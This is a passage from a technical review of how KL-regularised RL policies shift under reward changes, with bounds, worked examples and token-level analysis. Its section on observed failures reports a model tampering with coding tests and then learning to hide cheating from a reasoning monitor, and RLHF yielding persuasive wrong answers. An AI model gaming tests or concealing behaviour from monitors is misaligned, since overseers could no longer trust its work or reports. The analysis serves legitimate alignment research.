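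The TV bound implies the two end cases of Nair's theorem. A single response's probability cannot change by more than the TV, which gives the $\ell_\infty$ case. The span never exceeds the sum of $|\delta|$, which gives the $\ell_1$ case. The extreme policies also agree, since for a very small update the TV comes closest to its bound when half the probability gains reward and the other half loses it.

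### An example with three responses

Suppose the reference policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 1. The update adds 0.2 to the third response's reward only, so the span and the sup norm of the reward change are both 0.2. Because no other reward changes, the TV distance between the policies before and after the update equals the third response's gain in probability.

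| $\beta$ | Third response, old and new | TV | TV bound | KL, old to new | $\mathrm{Var}_\pi(\delta)/2\beta^2$ | KL bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3%, 2.8% | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.00048 | 0.00045 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 10.0%, 45.1% | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | 10.0%, 99.96% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 12.5 |

At $\beta=1$, the old policy gives the three responses 76.8%, 20.9% and 2.3%. The update multiplies the third response's odds by $e^{0.2}=1.22$, but its probability rises by only half a percentage point because it started so low. The bound of 0.05 is ten times too high because it must also cover a set of responses with 47.5% of the probability. The local formulas use the actual 2.3% and are much more accurate. The first-order shift, $p(1-p)\times0.2$, is 0.0045, against a true value of 0.0050.

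At $\beta=0.1$, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, so the first response falls from 90% under the reference to 0.04% under the old policy. The second and third have equal rewards, so they keep their nine-to-one ratio from the reference and get 90.0% and 10.0%. The update multiplies the third response's odds by $e^{2}\approx7.4$, from 1:9 to 7.4:9, which raises its probability to 45.1%. The TV is now three-quarters of its bound, which an update of this size would reach by moving a response from 26.9% to 73.1%. The variance formula now underestimates the KL, giving 0.18 when the true value is 0.29 from old to new and 0.41 from new to old, because $p(1-p)$ grows as the third response becomes more common.

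At $\beta=0.02$ the old policy is almost the same as at 0.1, with the last two responses at 90% and 10%, but the same update now multiplies the third response's odds by $e^{10}$, raising its probability to 99.96%. Since it started at 10%, it could gain at most 90 points, so the TV is just under 0.90. The bound of 0.99 corresponds to a response that starts at 0.7%, which the same update would raise to 99.3%. The first-order shift, $p(1-p)\times0.2/\beta$, also equals 0.90 here, but only by coincidence. Doubling the update would double this estimate to 1.8, although a probability cannot change by more than 1.

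In this last case, the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one is 6.7, which matches the true maximum for $H=10$ to one decimal place. It is so close because the starting probability that maximises KL at that value of $H$ is almost exactly the third response's 10%, whereas the one that maximises TV is 0.7%. The KL from new to old is only 2.3, or roughly $\log 10$, because the new policy nearly always gives a response that the old one gave a tenth of the time. The KL from old to new is much larger because the response that the old policy gave nine times in ten now has a probability of about 1 in 2,400.

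## Why can a tiny reward change flip behaviour when regularisation is weak?

In the last example, two of the three responses had equal rewards, and raising one of those rewards by 0.2 moved 90% of the policy's probability when $\beta$ was 0.02. At $\beta=0.001$, raising it by 0.01 would have the same effect. With no penalty, any increase would make that response the only optimal one.

### The best response can jump while the best value hardly moves

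When $\beta=0$, the objective is just expected reward, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it no longer refers to the starting model. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) note in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that several recent methods for tasks with checkable answers omit the KL penalty so that the policy can move further from the starting model.

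Without regularisation, the best achievable reward on a prompt is the largest $r(y)$. If no response's reward changes by more than $\|\delta\|_\infty$, the largest reward can't either, but a different response may now earn it. Suppose the two best answers have rewards of 0.80 and 0.79, and an update adds 0.02 to the second. The best achievable reward rises by only 0.01, but the optimal policy switches from always giving the first answer to always giving the second.

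*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) works out when such jumps can occur. It treats text generation as a sequence of actions, each of which is the choice of the next token. An action's value is the largest discounted future reward that the model can collect after taking it. Xu first shows that these optimal values change continuously with the reward, as the best achievable reward does for a single choice.

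The set of best actions has a weaker property, called upper hemicontinuity. If a sequence of rewards converges to $r$, and a sequence of best actions for those rewards also converges, then the limit of the actions is a best action for $r$. Xu derives this from Berge's maximum theorem, a standard result on how the maximisers of a function depend on the function. For a finite list of responses, a small enough update can therefore remove responses from the set of best ones but can't add any. A response whose reward is $g$ below the best can become a best response only if the span of the update is at least $g$.

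Xu then proves that the optimal policy is continuous in the reward wherever the best action is unique, both for the current reward and for all rewards close to it. Xu takes this to mean that small adjustments to the reward model produce only minor, predictable changes in the text. A stronger result holds for a finite list of responses. If the best response's reward is $g$ higher than the next best, an update with a span below $g$ leaves the unregularised optimum unchanged.

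Ties are where continuity fails. Suppose that actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ are equally good at some point in the text and that the policy chooses $a_1$. To prove a discontinuity, one needs rewards arbitrarily close to the original for which $a_2$ is the only best action. Adjusting the reward directly is awkward, because a change at one point in the text alters the values of earlier choices. Xu therefore works backwards:

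1. Add $\varepsilon$ to the value of $a_2$ at that point, nothing to the other tied actions, and at most $\varepsilon$ anywhere else.
2. Solve for the reward that would produce these values. The Bellman equation makes this possible, since it sets the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the discounted best value of what follows.
3. Check that this reward differs from the original by at most $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$, where $\gamma<1$ is the discount factor.

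As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the reward converges to the original, but the optimal policy chooses $a_2$ for every positive $\varepsilon$. For a single choice among whole responses, this means adding $\varepsilon$ to the reward of one tied response.

A policy that randomises over tied responses can still change sharply. If it splits its probability evenly among $m$ of them, a tiny bonus for one raises that response's probability from $1/m$ to 1, a total variation distance of $(m-1)/m$. That is 0.5 for two responses and 0.9 for ten. An uneven split can shift at least as much, because at least one tied response has a probability of $1/m$ or less, and a tiny bonus for that one also raises its probability to 1.

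The policies before and after such a jump score equally well under the old reward. The jump matters when the tied responses differ in a way that people care about but the reward omits. For example, two answers may both be correct, but only one follows the requested format. Xu calls a model that exploits such an omission a "clever slacker".

### Any penalty removes the jump but leaves a steep slope

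Take two responses, A and B, with equal reference probabilities, and let $g$ be A's reward minus B's. The KL-regularised optimum gives A the probability

$$p = \sigma(g/\beta)$$

which is continuous in $g$ for every positive $\beta$. Most of the change still happens within a few multiples of $\beta$: A goes from 10% to 90% as $g$ rises from $-2.2\beta$ to $2.2\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$ this requires the reward gap to change by 0.44, and at $\beta=0.001$ by 0.0044. Xu proves a continuity bound for an entropy bonus, which corresponds to a uniform reference, with an extra factor for the effect of future tokens. But continuity is little comfort if the slope is narrower than the errors in the reward. Two reward models trained from different random seeds could easily disagree by more than 0.0044 about which of two good answers is better, and by how much.

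With unequal reference probabilities, the steep part of the slope is no longer at equal rewards. The log odds of A over B become $g/\beta$ plus the log of their reference odds, so the two draw level when

$$g = -\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}$$

If the reference policy gives B a thousand times as often as A, A needs a reward lead of $6.9\beta$ to become as likely as B in the optimised policy. At $\beta=0.1$ that lead is 0.69, so if the two rewards are tied, the reference's preference for B keeps a small reward change from flipping the policy. At $\beta=0.001$ the lead is only 0.0069, so a small change can be enough to make A more likely than B.

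### How the penalty breaks ties

Let $M$ be the set of responses that share the highest reward on a prompt, and let $g$ now be their lead over the next best. Dividing every weight in $\pi^*$ by $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ leaves the responses in $M$ with their reference probabilities and multiplies the others by at most $e^{-g/\beta}$. As $\beta$ goes to zero the others vanish, so

$$\pi^*(y) \;\to\; \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(M)} \quad \text{for } y \in M$$

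and to zero for all other responses. In words, the limit is the reference policy restricted to the tied responses. If the reference gives three responses 50%, 30% and 20% and their rewards are 1, 1 and 0, the limit gives them 62.5%, 37.5% and nothing.

This limit also has the smallest KL divergence from the reference of any reward-maximising policy. Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) prove the corresponding result for decision problems with finitely many states and actions in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. With several steps, the limit need not be the restricted reference at every step, because the penalty also counts divergence at later steps. In their three-state example with a uniform reference, the limiting policy drops one of two equally good first actions because this lets it act more evenly over the long run.

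Xu describes the KL penalty as a tie-breaker. In the limit, the penalty selects one policy from the many that maximise reward, but this policy can still produce any of the tied responses. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that tied responses keep their reference proportions at any $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ therefore never makes a rare correct answer more common relative to a frequent one.

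Breaking the tie does not make the policy stable either. We can add a small $\varepsilon$ to the second response's reward in the example above. The policy returns to where it was before this update if $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero with $\beta$ fixed, but the second response takes all the probability if $\beta$ shrinks to zero with $\varepsilon$ fixed. The policy stays close to its old proportions only when $\beta$ is large compared with $\varepsilon$.

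Training without a penalty also breaks ties, in a way that depends on the algorithm. *RL's Razor* (2025) models policy-gradient training on correct-or-incorrect rewards as alternating between finding the always-correct distribution closest to the current policy and fitting the policy to it. If the policy can represent any distribution, one round gives the restricted reference. In Lambert's summary, the paper argues more broadly that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs favours good solutions that are close to the original policy in KL.

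Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, instead follow the exact gradient of expected reward with respect to the softmax scores. They find that the log ratio of two responses' probabilities changes at the rate $p_i a_i - p_j a_j$, where $p$ is a response's probability and $a$ is its reward minus the current average. So if two responses have the same above-average reward, the ratio shifts further in favour of the more probable one. For example, if three responses start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and have rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the ratio of the first to the second grows from 1.7 to about 3 by the time the third has fallen to 2%. The restricted reference would have kept it at 1.7. Without a penalty, the final mixture of equally good responses therefore depends partly on the path the optimiser took.

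### Sensitivity peaks at an intermediate $\beta$

It is tempting to conclude that a smaller $\beta$ always makes a policy more fragile. The worst case does get worse, since the bound on total variation grows as $1/\beta$. For a particular pair of responses, though, the first-order formula for a yes-or-no feature gives

$$\frac{dp}{dg} = \frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}$$

and $p(1-p)$ shrinks as one response takes over. With equal reference probabilities and a fixed gap $g$, we can write $u=g/\beta$ and maximise $u\,\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$. The maximum satisfies $u\tanh(u/2)=1$, which gives $u\approx1.54$, or $\beta\approx0.65g$. The better response then has a probability of about 82%.

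The table below gives the sensitivity for a reward gap of 1 and for an exact tie.

| $\beta$ | Better response's probability, gap of 1 | $dp/dg$, gap of 1 | $dp/dg$, tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.65 | 82% | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.03 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.0005 | 2.5 |

As $\beta$ rises above the peak, the penalty holds the policy near the reference, and sensitivity falls roughly as $1/(4\beta)$. As $\beta$ shrinks well below the peak, sensitivity falls roughly as $e^{-g/\beta}/\beta$, because the worse response is too rare for a small change in its odds to matter. At a tie, nothing offsets the factor of $1/\beta$, so sensitivity grows without limit as $\beta$ shrinks.

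A nearly greedy policy is thus very stable on some prompts and very fragile on others. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reward gap of 1 between two responses, an update that halves the gap leaves the better response at 99.3%. An update that closes the gap takes it to 50%, and one that puts the other response ahead by 0.5 takes it to 0.7%. If most prompts have a clear winner, retraining on a slightly different reward model would leave behaviour on most prompts unchanged, but could completely change it on the few where the best responses have rewards within a few multiples of $\beta$ of each other. An average over prompts would hide this pattern.

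### Correct-or-incorrect rewards produce many ties

A reward model fitted to human comparisons outputs a real number, so exact ties are rare, although near-ties on the scale of $\beta$ may be common. Exact ties are normal when a program checks the answer and gives 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Every derivation that reaches the right answer then earns the same reward, regardless of its length or clarity. Xu argues that these ties make such rewards a main source of instability.

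Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, roughly estimate how many substantially different ways there are to solve a maths problem correctly. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to list distinct solution methods for 1,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. As a deliberately low estimate, they took the smallest count for any problem, which was four. Each method can be written out in very many ways, so the number of tied responses is far larger.

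Adding a second component to the reward breaks these ties, and at a low $\beta$ even a small component is enough. GX-Chen and colleagues give $\beta=0.001$ as a value at which the optimum is effectively a single solution. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that, for any fixed KL penalty, the optimal policy gives the best strategy nearly all the probability once that strategy's lead divided by $\beta$ passes some threshold. For four methods with equal reference probabilities, a lead of $5.7\beta$ gives the best one 99% of the probability.

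The theorem treats each strategy as a single option with a fixed reward, which exaggerates the effect of a difference in accuracy. Suppose one method succeeds 90% of the time and another 85%, and only correctness is rewarded. In the optimum over whole responses, lowering $\beta$ removes the wrong answers of both methods, and the second method's share ends up only slightly below its share under the reference policy. By contrast, a bonus for using the first method raises the reward of every correct answer that uses it.

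### Smoothing costs reward

A larger $\beta$ makes the slope at a tie gentler, but it also leaves more probability on responses with lower rewards. We can bound the loss by comparing $\pi^*$ with the reference restricted to the best responses $M$. That restricted policy earns $r_{\max}$ and has a KL divergence of $\log(1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(M))$ from the reference. Since $\pi^*$ does at least as well on the regularised objective, and its own penalty is never negative,

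$$r_{\max} - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] \;\le\; \beta\log\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(M)}$$

The bound on the loss is proportional to $\beta$, and the slope at a tie is inversely proportional to $\beta$, so halving the slope doubles the bound. The loss can be large when the reference policy rarely produces the best responses.

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the optimal policy, which Matrenok and colleagues also use, multiplies the reference policy's odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If the reference policy solves a problem 1% of the time, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$ solves it 99.6% of the time. Raising $\beta$ to 0.5 makes the choice between two tied correct answers one-fifth as sensitive to small reward changes, but it lowers the success rate to 6.9%.

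Xu describes the drawback as a kind of blurring, in which the policy becomes less decisive and sometimes produces subtly flawed text whose reward is close to the best. How much this matters depends on how far one trusts the reward model. If it scores its top responses too highly, part of the lost reward does not reflect a real loss in quality.

### Are the observed failures really cliffs?

Xu uses the theory to explain several known failures of trained language models. One comes from an experiment by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, in which a model learned to pass coding tests by tampering with them. The researchers then penalised the model whenever a monitor detected cheating in its written reasoning. The model solved more problems honestly than before, but it also learned to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning, and the monitor almost never caught this.

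Xu interprets the shift from open to hidden cheating as a policy discontinuity, but acknowledges that the size of the reward change is unknown and may have been significant. The interpretation is partly sound, because both kinds of cheating pass the tests and so the old reward did tie them. But a large penalty would have eliminated open cheating even if its reward had started clearly higher, and hidden cheating and honest solutions would then have shared the probability it lost. Xu also argues that the direction of a reward change matters more than its scale, but this is true only at a tie.

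The optimal policy responds only to $\delta/\beta$, the reward change divided by the KL coefficient, so we can't infer the size of the reward change from the shift in behaviour alone. A large shift might come from a tiny reward change with an even smaller $\beta$, or from a large reward change.

Several of Xu's other cases involve large changes to the reward:

- **Instruction-following.** Fu and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-7B for reasoning raised its accuracy on mathematics from 13.6% to 28.4%, while the share of answers that met all of the user's constraints fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. This compares a model before and after training, so the reward change is the entire reward. A smooth response to a reward that omits the constraints could produce the same figures.
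- **Persuasive wrong answers.** Wen and colleagues found that RLHF raised human evaluators' ratings by 9.4 points while true performance fell by 1.8. This too is a before-and-after comparison.
- **Length control.** Aggarwal and Welleck subtracted 0.0003 from the reward for each token by which an answer missed a requested length. The coefficient looks tiny, but an answer that is 1,000 tokens off loses 0.3, when a correct answer earns only 1.
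- **Data mixtures.** Liang and colleagues removed whole datasets from training and saw large, uneven shifts in performance. Xu says it is unclear whether this was a small or a large change in the effective reward, and calls the evidence suggestive.

These cases support Xu's point that incomplete rewards lead to unwanted behaviour. They are weak evidence for cliffs, since none shows a large change in the policy following a reward change known to be small. Xu concedes that the theory lacks systematic quantitative tests, although Xu's own training runs, which slightly modified one of three reward models, come closer to such a test.

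A more direct test would train on the same reward update scaled to several sizes. If a tenth of the update still flips the behaviour, the old policy was probably near a tie. If only the full update flips it, there was a real reward gap between the responses to overcome. Each size would need several runs because, as Xu notes, randomness in training can also push a policy from one tied response to another. Two runs on the same reward might differ as much as two runs on slightly different rewards.

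## How do the bounds change when a response is built token by token?

The bounds so far treat a whole response as a single choice. A language model picks one token at a time, and each token affects which responses remain possible, so a reward update can change a token's probability because of text that might come hundreds of tokens later. Longer responses can make the policy more sensitive when the model earns a reward at every step, but not when a single reward arrives at the end, as in most RLHF.

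### Soft values

A Markov decision process is the usual model for a sequence of choices. It has states $s$, actions $a$, a probability $P(s'|s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$ for each action, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. In text generation, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token appended.

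The KL-regularised objective now charges for divergence at every step:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\Big(r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|s_t)\big)\Big)\right], \qquad s_0=s$$

The soft value $V^*(s)$ is the highest value of this that any policy can achieve from state $s$. The soft Q-value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the highest achievable after taking action $a$ first. They satisfy the soft Bellman equations:

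$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V^*(s'), \qquad V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

and the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(a|s)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta}$$

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives these relations for chains of reasoning steps. The problem in each state is the same as choosing a single response, with $Q^*$ in place of the reward. The one-step bounds therefore apply in every state, provided we know how far a reward update can move $Q^*$.

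### The discounted bound

Let $\delta(s,a)$ be the change in the reward for one step, and suppose that the policy is tabular, meaning that it can set the probabilities in each state separately. Xu bounds the change in $Q^*$ as follows. Call its largest change in any state $D$. The immediate reward contributes at most $\|\delta\|_\infty$. The soft value of the next state contributes at most $\gamma D$, because changing every Q-value by at most $D$ changes the log-sum-exp in the soft Bellman equation by at most $D$. So $D\le\|\delta\|_\infty+\gamma D$, which rearranges to $D\le\|\delta\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$. Using this in the one-step bound gives, for every state,

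$$\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi'(\cdot|s)\big)\;\le\;\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{2\beta(1-\gamma)}$$

Xu states the result for a mixture of several reward models, where the mixture weights may depend on the state but not on the update. Here $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change in any one of the reward models.

Xu's proof is for an entropy bonus, but it carries over to a KL penalty if the reference policy gives every action a positive probability. The penalty splits into two parts:

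$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\,\mathrm{entropy}(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)]$$

The KL-regularised problem with reward $r$ is therefore the entropy-regularised problem with reward $r+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The extra term is the same before and after the update, so $\delta$ is unchanged. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) also proves directly that the soft Bellman equation with a KL penalty has the two properties the proof needs: raising future values never lowers present ones, and adding $c$ to all future values adds $\gamma c$ to present ones.

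Those two properties also give a slightly sharper bound. If every one-step change lies between $m$ and $M$, every change in $Q^*$ lies between $m/(1-\gamma)$ and $M/(1-\gamma)$, so

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi'(\cdot|s)\big)\;\le\;\tanh\!\left(\frac{M-m}{4\beta(1-\gamma)}\right)$$

This bound can't be improved in general. Suppose an agent must choose between two loops and then stays in its chosen loop forever. If an update adds $d$ to the reward for each step in the first loop and nothing in the second, the gap between the two soft Q-values changes by $d/(1-\gamma)$. With the right starting probabilities, the change in the policy equals the bound.

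At $\gamma=0.99$ the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100, and at $\gamma=0.999$ it is 1,000. The RLHF objective for whole responses has no discount, so $\gamma=1$ and the bound is infinite. To get a finite bound in that case, we have to use more of the structure of text.

### Text with one reward at the end

Appending a token involves no randomness, and the reward model scores only the finished response. Set $\gamma=1$ and work backwards from the end. The soft Bellman equation makes $e^{V^*/\beta}$ at each prefix the average, under the reference policy, of its values one token later. Applying this repeatedly gives an average over complete responses:

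$$V^*(s)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\big|\,s\big]$$

where the average is over completions of the prefix $s$. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) gives the soft value in this form, as a scaled log partition function. The same token-level policy also comes out if one starts from the optimal distribution over whole responses and sums over continuations, as *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) does. The token-by-token optimum and the whole-response optimum are therefore the same policy. With $\gamma<1$ they would generally differ, because discounting shrinks the rewards of longer responses.

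A soft value can be much higher than the average reward. Suppose that 1% of the reference policy's completions of some prefix earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.01, and at $\beta=1$ the soft value is 0.017. At $\beta=0.1$ it is 0.54, because the optimised policy will favour the good completions after this prefix. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the soft value as lying between the average and maximum reward, at a point set by $\beta$.

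Some training algorithms score each token by the average reward the current policy earns when it completes the response from there. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) shows that one regularised step on these scores generally targets a different policy from the whole-response optimum. The bounds below apply to the whole-response optimum.

Let $\pi$ and $\pi'$ be the optimal policies before and after an update $\delta(x,y)$ to the final reward, and let $V'$ be the new soft value. Dividing the new average of exponentials by the old one gives

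$$V'(s)-V^*(s)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{\delta(x,y)/\beta}\,\big|\,s\big]$$

The right-hand side is a kind of average of $\delta$ over the completions of $s$, so it lies between the smallest and largest values of $\delta$ among them. This is true however many tokens remain. Each possible next token leads to a longer prefix, whose soft value changes by an amount in the same interval, and the one-step bound then gives

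$$\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi'(\cdot|s)\big)\;\le\;\tanh\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{span}_s(\delta)}{4\beta}\right)\;\le\;\tanh\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{span}(\delta)}{4\beta}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{span}_s(\delta)$ covers only the completions of $s$. There is no factor for length: the limit on the first token of a 2,000-token essay is the same as for a one-word answer if the span is the same. The limit can only tighten as the response goes on, since each token rules out some completions.

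The individual tokens can't all move by the maximum, either. For a token $a$ after the prefix $s$,

$$\log\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}=\frac{\big(V'(sa)-V^*(sa)\big)-\big(V'(s)-V^*(s)\big)}{\beta}$$

where $sa$ is the prefix with $a$ appended. When we add these up along a response, everything cancels except the first and last terms, which leaves $\delta(x,y)/\beta$ minus a constant, exactly as in the single-choice formula. The KL divergences also add up:

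$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi')=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot|s_t)\big)\right]\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{span}(\delta)^2}{8\beta^2}$$

If the span equals $\beta$, the KL divergence for the whole response is at most 0.125. If responses have 1,000 tokens, the average per token is at most 0.000125, though all of the divergence may come from one token.

Suppose that the old policy refuses a request 5% of the time and that its first token always reveals whether it will refuse. An update adds 0.1 to the reward of every refusal. At $\beta=0.05$ this multiplies the odds of a refusing first token by $e^2$, so the refusal rate rises to 28%. Every later token keeps its old probability given the tokens before it, because the update changes the reward of all completions with the same first token by the same amount. An update that rewards a closing disclaimer would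 instead affect only the end of the response, provided the disclaimer was equally likely whatever came before.

### Rewards for every token

Some reward models score each token or each reasoning step. Text is still deterministic, so we can add up the scores and treat the total as the reward for the response. The bound above then holds with the span of the *total* change. If a response has at most $T$ tokens and no token's reward changes by more than $\|\delta\|_\infty$, the total lies between $-T\|\delta\|_\infty$ and $T\|\delta\|_\infty$, and

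$$\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi'(\cdot|s)\big)\;\le\;\tanh\!\left(\frac{T\,\|\delta\|_\infty}{2\beta}\right)$$

So the horizon factor is back, with $T$ in the role of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

How much of the factor applies to a token depends on how strongly that token determines what follows. Suppose an update adds 0.001 to the reward of every French token, with $\beta=0.1$. If the first token settles which language the next 400 tokens will be in, French gains 0.4 in total and the odds of starting in French rise by a factor of about 55. If the model can switch languages freely, the first token's odds rise by only about 1%, because the choice doesn't affect later rewards.

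Adding the same constant to every reward also stops being harmless when responses vary in length. A bonus of 0.001 per token gives a response an extra 0.3 for being 300 tokens longer, which at $\beta=0.1$ multiplies its odds by about 20. The per-token update has a span of zero here, but the update to the total does not. (In the discounted bound this problem doesn't come up, because every path goes on forever and collects the constant at every step.)

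On the other hand, some large per-token updates have no effect. Kim and colleagues characterise all the reward functions that share an optimal policy. Any two of them differ by a term of the form

$$f(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,f(s')$$

for some function $f$ of the state. For undiscounted text, this is a change that moves credit from one token to another without changing the differences between the totals of any two responses to a prompt. If a new step-by-step reward model gives credit for a correct idea as soon as it appears, where the old one waited for the final line, the scores of individual tokens may change enormously while the optimal policy remains exactly the same. To judge a per-token update, one should therefore look at the totals.

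### Tools that return random results

A language model that uses tools doesn't control everything that enters its context. A web search may return different pages on different days, and code may fail for reasons outside the model's control. The state includes the tool's output, so the transition after a tool call is random.

Random tool outputs don't by themselves bring back the horizon factor. If the only reward comes at the end and its change lies between $m$ and $M$, the soft values of final states also change by between $m$ and $M$. One step earlier, $Q^*$ is an average of these soft values over the tool's possible outputs, so its change lies in the same range, and so does the change in the soft value obtained from it by log-sum-exp. The same argument applies at every step back to the start, so the bound for each action is still $\tanh(\mathrm{span}(\delta)/4\beta)$.

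The simple formula for the optimum does fail. Multiplying the reference probability of each complete trajectory by $e^{r/\beta}$ would make lucky tool outputs more likely, which the policy can't do. Zhang points out that the soft Bellman equations still hold when the formula fails for this reason, because they leave the tool's probabilities unchanged.

Suppose an agent with $\beta=0.1$ can either call an unreliable tool, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 10% and 0 otherwise, or take a safe action worth 0.5. The reference policy gives the two equal probability. The optimal policy compares expected rewards of 0.1 and 0.5, and calls the tool 1.8% of the time. If we tilted whole trajectories instead and read off the first action, the agent would call the tool 93.7% of the time, because tilting also raises the tool's chance of success, which the agent can't control. Liu proves that the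 tilted policy is also much harder to learn, with an example in which any method needs exponentially many samples in the horizon divided by $\beta$ to estimate it reliably.

The probability of an individual trajectory can also change by more than a factor of $e^{\mathrm{span}(\delta)/\beta}$. In text, the log-ratios along a response have a fixed total. When tools return random results, however, a setback can undo the gain from a good action, and the new policy can then favour good actions again, so the log-ratios keep adding up. Trajectories that exceed the factor this way are rare because they need a long run of setbacks.

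An agent's horizon matters if a change to the reward affects every step, for instance if a developer raises the penalty for each tool call. It also matters if the developer has the wrong model of the environment.

### The cost of keeping the old policy

For a single choice, a policy's shortfall from the best achievable objective is $\beta$ times its KL divergence to the optimal policy. The same is true in each state, with $Q^*$ as the reward:

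$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q^*(s,a)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|s)\big)=V^*(s)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|s)\big)$$

The left-hand side is the value of following $\pi$ for one step and the optimal policy afterwards, so that one step costs $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Adding up the cost of every step gives

$$V^*(s)-V^{\pi}(s)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|s_t)\big)\right]$$

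Without discounting, the sum is the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over whole trajectories. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel. Liu interprets the discounted sum as the KL divergence between the distributions of trajectories that stop at each step with probability $1-\gamma$.

Now return to the team that adopts a new reward model but keeps the old policy $\pi$. For text, the loss is still at most $\mathrm{span}(\delta)^2/8\beta$, as for a single choice. If the reward arrives at the end, the loss can't exceed $\mathrm{span}(\delta)$ either, because the new soft value exceeds the old one by at most $\max\delta$, and the old policy's own score changes by $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\delta]$, which is at least $\min\delta$. So

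$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\min\left\{\mathrm{span}(\delta),\;\frac{\mathrm{span}(\delta)^2}{8\beta}\right\}$$

The two limits are equal when the span is $8\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss from an update with a span of 2 is at most 2, whereas the quadratic limit alone gives 5.

Tools with random outputs don't change this result. If the reward update is added gradually, as $t\delta$ with $t$ rising from 0 to 1, the second derivative of the soft value with respect to $t$ is $1/\beta$ times the part of the variance of $\delta$ that comes from the policy's choices of action. The rest of the variance comes from the tools' randomness. The total can't exceed $\mathrm{span}(\delta)^2/4$, so neither can the policy's part, and integrating twice gives the same quadratic bound.

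### Learning the environment from samples

A policy can also end up wrong because the developer optimised it in an inaccurate simulation of the environment. Let $\hat P$ be the simulated transition probabilities, and let $\hat Q$ and $\hat V$ be the soft values computed from them. We can rewrite the soft Bellman equation for $\hat Q$ in terms of the true probabilities $P$:

$$\hat Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\xi(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\hat V(s'),\qquad \xi(s,a)=\gamma\sum_{s'}\big(\hat P(s'|s,a)-P(s'|s,a)\big)\hat V(s')$$

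The resulting policy is exactly the optimal policy in the true environment after a reward update of $\xi$. Errors about the environment therefore act like a reward update at every step, and the horizon factor applies to them.

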